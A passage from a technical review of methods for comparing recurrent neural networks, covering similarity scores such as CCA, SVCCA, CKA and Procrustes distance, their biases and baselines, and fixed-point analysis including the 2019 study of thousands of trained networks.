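A variance cutoff treats every direction as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, and they concluded that the corresponding directions were mostly noise. Their projection-weighted CCA replaces the plain mean with

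Σ α_i ρ_i, where α_i is proportional to Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|.

The vector h_i holds the values of the i-th canonical direction over all rows, scaled to length 1, and x_j holds the activity of unit j. A direction therefore gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the units' activity. In a test with 200 artificial units, some units carried a signal shared by the two networks and the rest carried independent noise. As the share of noise units grew, the plain mean fell steeply, the weighted mean changed little, and the SVCCA score fell by an amount in between. The weights are computed from only one network, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

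### Measures that keep the variances

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) omits the whitening. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define its linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA also equals the cosine of the angle between the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is read as one long list of numbers. Each matrix has one row and one column per hidden state and contains the dot product of every pair of states in one network. CKA is 1 if the two matrices are proportional, and 0 if no direction in one network correlates with any direction in the other.

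CKA sums the squared correlations between each principal component of X and each principal component of Y, weighted by the product of their variances. These weights are proportional to the squares of the singular values, which favours the largest directions much more strongly than the weighting Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe, which is proportional to the singular values themselves.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud of states to fit the other as closely as possible:

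d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. No trial and error is necessary, because d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗. This form also works for networks with different numbers of units. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, also give an angular version,

θ(X, Y) = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) ),

which disregards overall size. It runs from 0° for identical shapes to 90° when the networks have no linear relation. If both networks have the same number of active directions and the researcher whitens both matrices first, the quantity inside the arccos becomes the mean canonical correlation. Whitening them partially gives a range of measures between Procrustes distance and CCA.

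Linear predictivity measures how well a linear map can predict one network's states from the other's. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, define it as

r²(X → Y) = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where M can be any matrix. The direction of prediction matters. Suppose the first network's activity varies along two directions, while the second network's varies along the same two and 198 unrelated ones, all with equal variance. The second network predicts the first perfectly, with a score of 1, but the first predicts only 2/200 of the second's variance, for a score of 0.01. Both canonical correlations are 1, while linear CKA is 0.1. Qian and Pehlevan point out that activity irrelevant to the task can push CKA and one direction of predictivity arbitrarily close to 0 in this way, even when part of the second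 network still implements the first network's solution.

### What each measure ignores

The table shows which differences leave each score unchanged. Its last two columns give the scores for an invented example in which each network's activity has two uncorrelated directions, with variances 100 and 1. The networks match perfectly in one direction and are unrelated in the other.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Only the large direction matches | Only the small direction matches |
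|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | ignored | ignored | ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA (95%) | ignored | ignored | ignored only if the retained subspace stays the same | 1 | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | counts in the network that supplies the weights | ignored | counts in the network that supplies the weights | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counts | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Procrustes (cosine of the angle) | ignored | ignored | counts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
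| Linear predictivity | ignored | ignored | ignored in the predicting network only | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The table omits the plain Procrustes distance d because it is not a score between 0 and 1. Rotating either network's hidden states does not change d, but rescaling them does.

Ignoring rotations and reflections is the easiest choice to defend. They preserve every distance and dot product between states, and they include harmless changes such as renumbering units or flipping their signs. But most rotations are not symmetries of a tanh network, so two networks can have a Procrustes distance of zero without being equivalent.

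In a tanh network, the size of the activity determines how strongly the tanh distorts it, so uniform scaling matters even though the readout weights can compensate for it. A researcher who wants to distinguish a nearly linear network from a saturated one should therefore use the plain distance d.

The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is similar. If a map A transforms the hidden states, a readout that first applies the inverse of A gives the same outputs. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to such maps, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. They also found that networks trained from different random initializations share their largest principal components, which suggests that the variances carry information. A recurrent network also generally cannot produce the transformed states, because its update rule applies a squashing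 function.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initializations. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA and SVCCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. But on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best.

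According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks with independent random starts. The evidence from recurrent networks favors CKA less clearly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results from both methods when they checked whether networks cluster by architecture or activation function.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that each score preserves different information, so a rise in one does not show that two networks are converging in every respect. These measures also detect only linear relations, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that they are poorly suited to states that lie on highly curved surfaces.

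### Scoring W and −W

The two-unit networks W and −W from the previous section have identical states at even steps and opposite states at odd steps. They show how much a similarity score depends on which states are compared.

| States compared | Canonical correlations | Linear CKA | Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.51 | 41° |
| Steps 0 to 3 | 1 and 0 | 0.09 | 76° |
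| Steps 0 to 7 (full cycle) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 90° |
| Steps 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0° |
| Steps 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0° |

CCA gives a trivially perfect score on this task because the task covers only three steps, 0 to 2. After centring, the three numbers in each column add up to zero, so only two of them can vary freely. Two columns that are not proportional to each other can therefore be combined to reproduce any other centred column exactly. Every pair of two-unit networks would score 1, whatever their dynamics, unless one network's states lay on a straight line.

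CKA is lower because the variances differ. The difference between the two units' activities, divided by √2, is 0.71, 0 and −0.71 in both networks. Their sum, divided by √2, is 0.71, 1 and 0.71 under W but 0.71, −1 and 0.71 under −W. The two sums have a correlation of −1, so CCA treats them as a match. But the variance of the sum is about 34 times as large under −W, which lowers CKA to 0.51.

Over the full cycle, every score indicates no relation between the networks, although both visit the same eight points on the same circle. This is because the measures compare states that occur at the same time, and the networks visit the points in different orders. The even steps alone give perfect agreement. So do the odd steps alone, because multiplying every state by −1 is a rotation by 180 degrees. But no single rotation aligns both sets, and the positive products from the even steps exactly cancel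 the negative ones from the odd steps.

The scores also depend on whether states from different steps are compared separately or stacked into one matrix. Morcos and colleagues ran a linear recurrent network, whose weights rotate its state, from 1,000 random starting states. They compared the states of all the runs at one step with those at the final step, and CCA correctly gave perfect similarity. If we started W and −W from the same 1,000 random states and compared them separately at each step, every measure in the table would also give perfect agreement. If we stacked the eight steps of a cycle into one matrix, the scores would be close to 0. Comparing each step separately allows a different alignment each time, so it can hide a difference in how the states evolve.

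Testing the map on states that were not used to fit it exposes the trivial match. The linear map that carries W's centred states exactly onto those of −W over steps 0 to 2 predicts a state of (2.71, 4.12) for −W at step 3, but the actual state is (0.71, −0.71). *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) guards against this problem with five-fold cross-validation for measures that fit a map, such as Procrustes and linear predictivity. It fits the map on four fifths of the data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and averages the results over the five splits.

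The choice of states also matters in larger systems. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech, most of them from neural networks, with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. They used representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between pairs of items in one system with the corresponding distances in another. Pre-trained models had an average advantage of about 0.05 over simple spectral features, but estimates of this advantage from two random choices of five English vowel categories differed by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories had no measurable effect on the average advantage. With larger sets of vowels, the ranking of the models was much more stable than the size of the gaps between them.

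Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every item in the comparison and varying the rule that decides which data to include. For a recurrent network, the equivalent would be to report exactly which trials and time steps went into X and Y, and repeat the comparison separately for the delay and response periods.

### How many samples a score needs

The trivial match over three steps is a special case of a general theorem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a network has at least as many independent units as there are samples, any score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same result whatever the network's activity. With that many units, an invertible linear map can turn one set of states into any other, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

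CCA scores are too high well before that limit. If two unrelated networks each have d units, and their activity is random and varies equally in all directions, their expected mean squared canonical correlation over n samples is d/(n − 1). For 128 units, this is 0.5 with 257 samples and about 0.013 with 10,000. Linear CKA has a similar bias. Its expected value in the same situation is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated 128-unit networks score about 0.5 with 128 samples.

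Each time step of a recurrent network adds a row of data, but successive hidden states are often nearly the same, so 3,000 rows from 100 trials may contain much less information than 3,000 independent states. Williams and colleagues found that measures allowing more flexible alignments need more samples before their values settle, because they can fit more of the noise.

One remedy is debiased CKA, which corrects the expected value for the number of samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends it when units outnumber samples, as they often do in brain data. The corrected score can be negative. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to one model's states, or shuffling how samples were paired between the two models, raised uncorrected CKA even though these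 changes weakened the real relation.

The usual correction assumes that the researcher has recorded every unit. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that when the data cover only some of the neurons, the correction can make two perfectly aligned populations look dissimilar. The paper proposes an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. Missing neurons are mainly a problem in comparisons with brains, since anyone who trains an artificial network can record all of its units.

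### What to compare a score with

A CKA of 0.8 between networks trained from two seeds is hard to interpret by itself, because it could be nearly the highest value the data allow or about the same as the value for two untrained networks.

A researcher can estimate the upper limit by comparing two independent samples from the same network. Comparing identical states always gives 1, so it only checks the code. In a task with noisy inputs, for instance, one can average the hidden states for each condition and time step over half of the trials, do the same for the other half, and compare the averages. If a network scores only 0.9 against itself, then 0.88 between two seeds is close to the limit. Khaous and Wisniewski made this kind of comparison for their acoustic reference and found a median reliability of 0.997. They caution that a systematic error would appear in both halves, so it would not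 lower this figure.

Training the same network from several seeds shows how much the results vary when only the random start changes. An effect of architecture or training data is convincing only if it exceeds this variation. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares 25 language models, with five seeds for each of five training corpora. It uses CKA between seeds to measure how reproducible a representation is, and CKA between corpora to measure how distinctive it is. The variation between seeds may be small. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks on context-dependent integration, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. The networks' states predicted one another almost perfectly, though slightly less well when networks with smaller starting weights predicted those with larger ones.

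Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the shared inputs. Two random recurrent networks that receive the same pulses will both respond to them, so their states will correlate even before training. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study, untrained networks scored 0.50 with representational similarity analysis (RSA), 0.67 with linear CKA and 0.83 with a Procrustes score. The advantage of pre-trained models over spectral features was about four times as large with RSA as with the Procrustes score (0.047 against 0.012). As a share of the range between untrained networks and a perfect match, the advantage was 9.4% with RSA and 6.7% with Procrustes, so much of the apparent disagreement came from the different scales. The untrained baseline isn't always low, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that trained networks sometimes resembled untrained networks of the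 same architecture more than trained networks of another.

Shuffling shows what score to expect by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in random order and recalculate the score, typically 200 times. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the observed score s into

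max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

The result is 0 for any score within the normal range of chance, and 1 still means a perfect match. If an analysis reports the best of many scores, such as the highest among all pairs of layers, the same selection must be applied to each shuffle, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. For W and −W over steps 0 to 2, every shuffle gives a mean canonical correlation of 1, so the observed 1 is not evidence of similarity.

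Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees require interchangeable samples, and that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. Successive states of a recurrent network are not interchangeable. Shuffling individual time steps would disrupt the smooth change of states within each trial and set the threshold too low. Shuffling whole trials avoids this, but it also preserves any time course that all trials share, so it tests only whether the two networks distinguish between trials in similar ways.

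### From distances to a map

Comparing fifty networks trained from different seeds produces a table of 1,225 pairwise distances. To visualise such a table, researchers often use multidimensional scaling, which assigns each network i a point y_i on a map and moves the points until the distances between them match the measured distances d_ij as closely as possible. A common version minimises the sum of (d_ij − ‖y_i − y_j‖)² over all pairs. Networks with similar hidden states then appear close together, and researchers can colour the points by architecture or seed to look for clusters. The axes have no meaning, since rotating the map leaves all the distances unchanged.

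For such a map to make sense, the measure should behave like an ordinary distance, including that the distance from A to C should not exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A distance defined as one minus a similarity can violate this rule. Suppose the angle is 20° between A and B, 20° between B and C, and 40° between A and C. One minus the cosine gives distances of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.23, so the distance from A to C is almost twice the sum of the other two.

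Williams and colleagues found such violations in about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks, and in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain areas. They recommend taking the arccos of the mean canonical correlation instead of subtracting it from one, because the resulting angle avoids these violations. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise uses the arccos of CKA as a distance between networks.

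Even with a proper distance, a two-dimensional map can distort the relations between networks. Four networks that are all equally far from one another fit at the corners of a tetrahedron, but no arrangement in two dimensions keeps all six distances equal. Fifty equally distant networks would need 49 dimensions. If every seed gave an equally different solution, a two-dimensional map would place some networks closer together than others, and a reader might mistake the grouping for real structure. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions reproduced the distances in their data well, while two distorted them badly. A cluster on a map therefore needs checking against the original distances.

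## Comparing fixed points: the method and the 2019 study of thousands of networks

Geometric scores compare the states that two networks visit on a set of trials. They don't show what either network would do if pushed to another state. Fixed points describe the dynamics more directly, because they are properties of the update rule. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the fixed points of thousands of trained networks and found that the fixed points varied far less than the geometry of the hidden states. Later papers cite this result as evidence that a task largely determines its solution, whatever the architecture or seed.

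### Searching for fixed points

The simplest way to find a fixed point is to run a network under constant input until its state stops changing, but this finds only stable points. A state converges to a saddle only if it has no deviation along the directions that lead away from the saddle. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, point out that such states fill zero volume, so a simulation will practically never reach a saddle. Running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel states in every direction, but it also misses saddles.

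Sussillo and Barak turn the search into a minimisation. For a network that updates in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

where the input x stays constant. This is half the squared distance that the state h would move in its next step, so it is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The search adjusts h gradually to reduce q instead of letting the network move it. It can therefore stop at a point that the network itself would leave.

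A network with one unit and no input shows the difference. Let its rule be

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}).

The network has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and eventually settles at 0.96. A search that starts at 0.1 and reduces q in small steps arrives at 0 instead. The search reaches 0 from every start between −0.44 and 0.44, and reaches −0.96 or 0.96 from every start further out.

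Each search finds only one point, so researchers repeat it from many starting states, usually states the network visits during its task. Sussillo and Barak used 600 such states for a network trained on the 3-bit flip-flop. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000, taken from networks classifying texts as positive or negative.

The constant input depends on the task. In the flip-flop, researchers set the pulses to zero to see what the network does between pulses. In sine-wave generation, they leave the frequency command on, so each command gives a different update rule with its own fixed points. In context-dependent integration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues keep the context cue on and set both noisy streams to zero.

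Some searches stop at a state where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables that change at the rates

du/dt = v − (u² + ¼ + a) and dv/dt = u − v.

When a is negative, there are two fixed points, at u = v = ½ ± √(−a). They merge when a reaches 0 and disappear when it becomes positive. But for a slightly above 0, q still has a minimum near where they merged, at (½, ½ + a/2). With a = 0.01, the state's speed at this minimum is only about 0.007. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are 0 and −2, so nearby states approach a line quickly and then drift slowly along it. Kurtkaya and colleagues' toy model of slow points works the same way. Such a "ghost" of a fixed point can hold a memory for as long as a trial requires, but a strict list of fixed points would omit it.

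### Classifying the points

The next step is to calculate the Jacobian at each fixed point found and count the eigenvalues with magnitude above 1, which gives the number of unstable dimensions. In the one-unit network, the Jacobian is the single number 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at the middle point, h = 0, and 0.17 at the outer ones. A small deviation from the middle point therefore doubles at each step, while one from either outer point shrinks to about a sixth of its size.

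The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies relying on a linear approximation. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that near a hyperbolic fixed point, the full dynamics are qualitatively the same as the linearised ones. For a network that updates in steps, "hyperbolic" means that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A line attractor breaks this condition because a deviation along the line neither grows nor shrinks. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for networks that integrate evidence, although the paper adds that this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

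### Turning fixed points into a graph

To compare two networks, a researcher needs more than two lists of points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also wanted to ignore where the points lie, so they recorded how the points are connected. They nudged the state a small distance off a fixed point, ran the network and noted which fixed point it reached, 100 times for each point. The fixed points then become the nodes of a graph, and each arrow carries the share of nudges that led from one node to another. For the one-unit network, the result is:

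| Starting near | Ends at −0.96 | Ends at 0 | Ends at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | about 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A stable point has only an arrow back to itself, while an unstable one has arrows to the stable points around it.

Comparing two of these tables requires knowing which node in one network corresponds to which node in the other. Finding the best match between two graphs is a hard problem in general. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided it by sorting each network's fixed points by the outputs they produce: by the first output, then by the second where the first is equal, and so on. (In practice this means treating nearly equal outputs as equal. Otherwise −1.001 would always come before −0.999, regardless of the other outputs.) If A and B are the sorted tables, the distance between the networks is

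d(A, B) = √( Σ (A_ij − B_ij)² ).

A second one-unit network, with the rule h_t = tanh(1.5h_{t−1}), has fixed points at −0.86, 0 and 0.86 and the same graph as the first. The measured distance between them would still not be exactly zero, because 100 nudges estimate the shares in the middle row only to within about 0.05. Two measurements of the same network would typically be about 0.1 apart. The networks differ in how well they preserve a memory, since a small error shrinks to 17% of its size at each step in the first network and to 39% in the second. But the graph doesn't record these rates, and topological conjugacy doesn't depend on them either.

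The graph also has no node for a cycle. In the linear networks W and −W, the origin is the only fixed point, and a nudged state circles it forever. Both graphs are therefore a single isolated node, although the two networks are not conjugate. The eigenvalues of their Jacobians differ, corresponding to a rotation of 45 degrees per step under W and 135 degrees under −W. For tasks that involve oscillation, the eigenvalues therefore matter more than the graph.

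### The design of the 2019 study

Maheswaranathan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network's architecture affects its solution. They trained vanilla, GRU, LSTM and update-gate (UGRNN) networks. A UGRNN has a single set of gates that control how much old activity each unit keeps. Each network used either tanh or ReLU, had 64, 128 or 256 units, and was trained with one of four penalties on large weights, ranging from 0.00001 to 0.01. This gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations.

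For each configuration, the researchers used random search to find a good learning-rate schedule and a good limit on gradient size. They then trained networks from 30 random seeds per configuration, which made 2,880 networks per task. Training lasted 20,000 updates, each based on 64 trials, and all the networks they analysed reached low error. LSTM networks with ReLU did not learn sine-wave generation well, so that task had 84 configurations.

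The 2019 study measured the distances between networks in two ways, using SVCCA and comparing fixed points. It then mapped each set of distances by multidimensional scaling to see whether networks grouped by architecture or activation function.

### Eight memories at the corners of a cube

Three copies of the one-unit network, one for each bit, can solve the 3-bit flip-flop if the input weights are strong enough for a pulse to switch a unit. Each unit has three fixed points, so the whole network has 3³ = 27, arranged in a cube. At the 8 corners, which are stable, all three units hold a bit. At the middles of the 12 edges, one unit is at its unstable midpoint. Two units are at their midpoints at the centres of the 6 faces, and all three are at the centre of the cube.

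The trained networks in the 2019 study worked in the same general way. Their hidden states roughly traced the corners of a cube, with eight stable fixed points for the eight memories. Saddles with one, two or three unstable dimensions directed the state to the correct corner. The trajectories looked alike in every architecture, but SVCCA separated the networks by architecture and by activation function. The map based on transition graphs showed much less grouping by either.

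Sussillo and Barak had earlier tested whether a network uses its saddles. They increased the size of an input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The state passed closer to the saddle between two memories with each step, until the pulse was large enough to carry it across to the other memory.

Their network had 1,000 units and fed its output back into itself. They used a different training method, which changed only the output weights. The trained network had 26 fixed points: the eight memories, 16 saddles with one unstable dimension, and two points with four unstable dimensions and no obvious use. A cube has only 12 edges, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Both studies found eight stable memories, but the unstable points differed from the ideal plan in at least one network that performed the task well.

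### One oscillation for each frequency

For sine-wave generation, the command set a frequency between 0.01 and 0.05 cycles per step, so a full cycle took 20 to 100 steps. For every command, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a single fixed point in the middle of the loop that the hidden state followed.

This point is slightly unstable. The Jacobian has one pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude a little above 1, so a small deviation spirals outwards. As activity grows, the squashing function dampens it, and the state settles into a loop of constant size. The angle of the eigenvalues gives the rotation speed, which should be between 3.6 and 18 degrees per step for these commands. The measured angles agreed well with the commands, but the remaining errors differed slightly and systematically between architectures and between activation functions.

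The state stays far from the fixed point while it produces the wave, so it isn't obvious that a linear approximation should work. Sussillo and Barak checked this in a 200-unit network trained on 51 frequencies. Along every loop, the linear term was at least twice as large as the next term in the approximation. They also found a second fixed point outside the loop for each of the four slowest frequencies.

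In the sine-wave task, a network can move between fixed points that exist under different commands only if its input changes, so the transition graph contains little information. For this task and for integration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead connected fixed points that were nearest neighbours in state space. The sine-wave networks showed no systematic grouping in the resulting map, but in the SVCCA map they again grouped by architecture and activation function.

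### A line attractor, with exceptions

In context-dependent integration, every architecture formed an approximate line attractor for each context. SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, as before. The fixed-point map grouped them by activation function, but not strongly by architecture.

That grouping is an exception to the study's general finding. It may partly reflect the change of method. A nearest-neighbour graph depends on the spacing of the fixed points, which conjugacy need not preserve, so the graph may have measured some geometry along with the dynamics.

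The linearised dynamics revealed a clearer difference. Maheswaranathan and colleagues split each Jacobian into modes, which are independent patterns of activity:

J = Σ λ_a r_a ℓ_aᵀ.

Here ℓ_a determines how much of an input enters mode a, r_a is the mode's pattern of activity, and λ_a is the factor that multiplies the mode's amplitude at each step. A mode with λ = 1 keeps its amplitude indefinitely. Over the 30 steps of a trial, a mode with λ = 0.99 keeps 74% of its amplitude and one with λ = 0.9 keeps 4%.

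To measure how many modes the networks used to store the running sum, the researchers applied an input of size 1 and removed the modes one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalue. The vanilla networks needed only one mode, which had an eigenvalue of 1. The gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the sum over several modes.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe these as essentially the same integration strategy. That is fair if the question is whether the network stores a sum along a line of slow states. But a disturbance confined to one mode should erase the sum in a vanilla network but only part of it in a gated one, so someone studying robustness would count them as different. An anonymous reviewer of their paper added that the vanilla network is a special case of the gated ones. On that view, the gated networks could also have used a single mode, and the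 difference reflects which solutions training finds most easily.

| Task | SVCCA map | Fixed-point map | Differences in the linearised dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit flip-flop | Grouped by architecture and activation | Much less grouping | Not a focus of the analysis |
| Sine-wave generation | Grouped by architecture and activation | No systematic grouping | Small differences in frequency |
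| Context-dependent integration | Grouped by architecture and activation | Grouped by activation, not strongly by architecture | Number of modes that store the sum |

### How far the claim of universality goes

The 2019 paper makes a fairly cautious claim, that the arrangement of fixed points "often appears universal" across architectures. Later descriptions are broader. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes the topology of fixed points as invariant to network type "across many tasks", and Al Mubasher and Awad call the solutions dynamically equivalent. The evidence comes from three tasks, and there are several reasons to read it more narrowly.

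Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared only networks with the most common number of fixed points, because Euclidean distance is not defined between tables of different sizes. More than 90% of the networks had that number, which is strong evidence of similarity given how varied they were. But the map therefore left out the networks most likely to have a different solution. For a study of random seeds, it also matters how the discarded networks were distributed across configurations. A loss of 10% could mean three of the 30 seeds in every configuration, which would show that the seed can change the solution, or all 30 seeds in nine or ten configurations, which would not.

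The comparison also rests largely on two-dimensional maps. The reviewer quoted above found these convincing in most cases, but called them qualitative and asked for a number to summarise the similarity. With such a number, the study could have compared the spread among the 30 seeds of one configuration with the spread between configurations.

The most serious objection is that the tasks may determine the result. The same reviewer of Maheswaranathan and colleagues argued that if there is always one fixed point per condition, the task's structure would probably give every network the same topology, whatever it had learned. Another reviewer thought the tasks seemed to allow only one strategy, which would make the agreement somewhat trivial, and asked whether networks would still agree on other tasks.

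Mathematics supports the objection for sine-wave generation. Under constant input, a vanilla tanh network maps every state with activities between −1 and 1 to another such state. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from this set of states to itself has at least one fixed point, so even an untrained network has one for every command. Training does account for the slow spiral away from the fixed point at the right frequency. But the task already requires the output to have that frequency, so the match between the spiral and the output mainly shows that the oscillation is close to linear. As the first reviewer noted, the essential feature of the solution is the limit cycle rather than the fixed point inside it.

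The objection is weaker for the flip-flop. The task requires eight distinct states that last until the next pulse, but they don't have to be fixed points. Each memory could be a small limit cycle in directions that don't affect the readout, and the output would still be steady. Some of Turner and colleagues' delayed-discrimination networks store amplitudes on cycles in roughly this way. Because the task allows such cycles, the use of fixed points by networks from so many configurations and seeds is a real finding.

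### What the search can miss

Only the unstable points can distinguish flip-flop networks that have eight memories. If the search found only the stable points, every such network would have the same graph of eight nodes, each with an arrow to itself. Chen and colleagues note that the 2019 measure depends on locating the unstable points, which is difficult in a network with many units.

Minimising q can find saddles, but it does not guarantee that it has found them all, since each search reaches only a point downhill from where it started. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, use a different approach. It starts from a direction c and looks for all states that the network would move exactly along c, forwards or backwards:

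F(h) − h = αc.

Because α can vary as well as h, the system has one more unknown than it has equations, so its solutions generally form curves. A curve passes through a fixed point wherever α = 0, so following a curve can lead from one fixed point to the next. Following one curve may not reach every fixed point, since the solutions may form several separate curves. According to Chen and colleagues, this method found a rather different set of fixed points than Sussillo and Barak's method did.

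A complete search is possible for some networks. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any given on-off pattern the update rule is linear, so a matrix inversion gives the candidate fixed point. A network of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ patterns, far too many to check. But if its recurrent matrix has rank 2, the fixed points all lie in one plane, which the units' thresholds divide into at most 8,257 regions, each with a single on-off pattern. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) presents a method for such networks that is guaranteed to find every fixed point with a fixed amount of computation. The paper compares it with an approximate method that starts from a guessed pattern, solves for the fixed point and revises the pattern if the two are inconsistent. The approximate method did not find all 17 fixed points of one 128-unit network.

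Missed fixed points could bias the 2019 comparison in either direction. If a search missed a saddle in one network, that network would appear to have an unusual number of fixed points and the researchers would discard it, even if its dynamics were typical. If the searches missed the same kind of saddle in every network, real differences among those saddles would not appear in the graphs.

### Computation on the way to a fixed point

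If a network does most of its computation while its state is still moving toward the fixed points, even a complete list of those points may be of little use for understanding how it performs a task. Turner and colleagues built their graphs from trajectories for this reason.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) shows how fixed points can explain a state that never settles. The paper studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. The network's memory changes at each step, and so does its fixed point. Holding the memory constant at each step in turn gives a series of fixed points that form a curve. The largest eigenvalue at these points has a median magnitude of 0.15, so the state nearly reaches the current fixed point in a single step, but by then the fixed point has moved. The state therefore follows the curve one step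 behind. A search under one constant input would have found only one point on this curve.

### Why one study found sameness and the other variety

Turner and colleagues describe their results as "superficially opposite" to those of the 2019 study. They write that the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and from their use of unexpected inputs. Looser training settings cannot explain it, because the 2019 study found similar fixed points even though it varied architecture, size, activation function and weight penalty, while Turner and colleagues found different solutions among networks with identical settings.

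Both studies used context-dependent integration, which helps to separate the two explanations. Turner and colleagues' integration networks differed only in degree, even on unfamiliar sequences, so unexpected inputs do not produce qualitative differences in every task. In the timing tasks, unexpected inputs exposed existing differences that had little effect on ordinary trials. The 2019 study did not test its networks on unexpected inputs, so it could have missed similar differences in the flip-flop and sine-wave networks.

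Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about why some tasks allow variety, which is that it depends on whether a task requires output throughout the trial or just at the end. A flip-flop trial of 100 steps specifies 300 output values, while a delayed-discrimination trial requires one informative answer. But even 300 values constrain only the three directions that the readout uses, and a network of 128 units has many others in which its activity could differ. The conjecture is plausible but not obviously right, and Kurtkaya and colleagues' results support only part of it.

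Turner and colleagues' graphs include limit cycles and the paths a state takes after each pulse, while the 2019 graphs contain only fixed points and the links between them. Some of the similarity found in 2019 may therefore come from that study's coarser measure. Flip-flop memory and sine-wave generation are also two of the four tasks on which Huang and colleagues trained their 3,400 networks. Their study compares dynamics as well as weights and behaviour, so its results can show whether networks trained on these tasks differ in ways that a fixed-point graph omits.

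## Why geometric scores can disagree with the computation

The 2019 study found that geometric scores separated networks whose fixed points looked alike. One of its experiments also showed that a trained network can have a higher geometric similarity score with a network that cannot do the task than with another trained network.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the hidden states of trained and untrained vanilla networks given inputs from a context-dependent integration task. In one set of four networks, the trained tanh network had a higher average canonical correlation with both untrained networks (one tanh, one ReLU) than with the trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other, on average, than to tanh networks.

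The 2019 paper concludes that SVCCA and CKA may be more sensitive to modelling choices than to task performance. It does not test why, so the two explanations below are inferences.

Geometric scores can disagree with the computation partly because all the networks receive the same input. For example, a perfect integrator keeps a running sum of its input, while a unit with no memory copies only its current input. If the input is constant within each trial and balanced around zero across trials, the copying unit's activity over 30 steps has a correlation of 0.87 with the true running sum, because both are positive on some trials and negative on the others. With noisy inputs like those in the task, the correlation is still 0.49. An untrained network can therefore look rather like an integrator without integrating its input.

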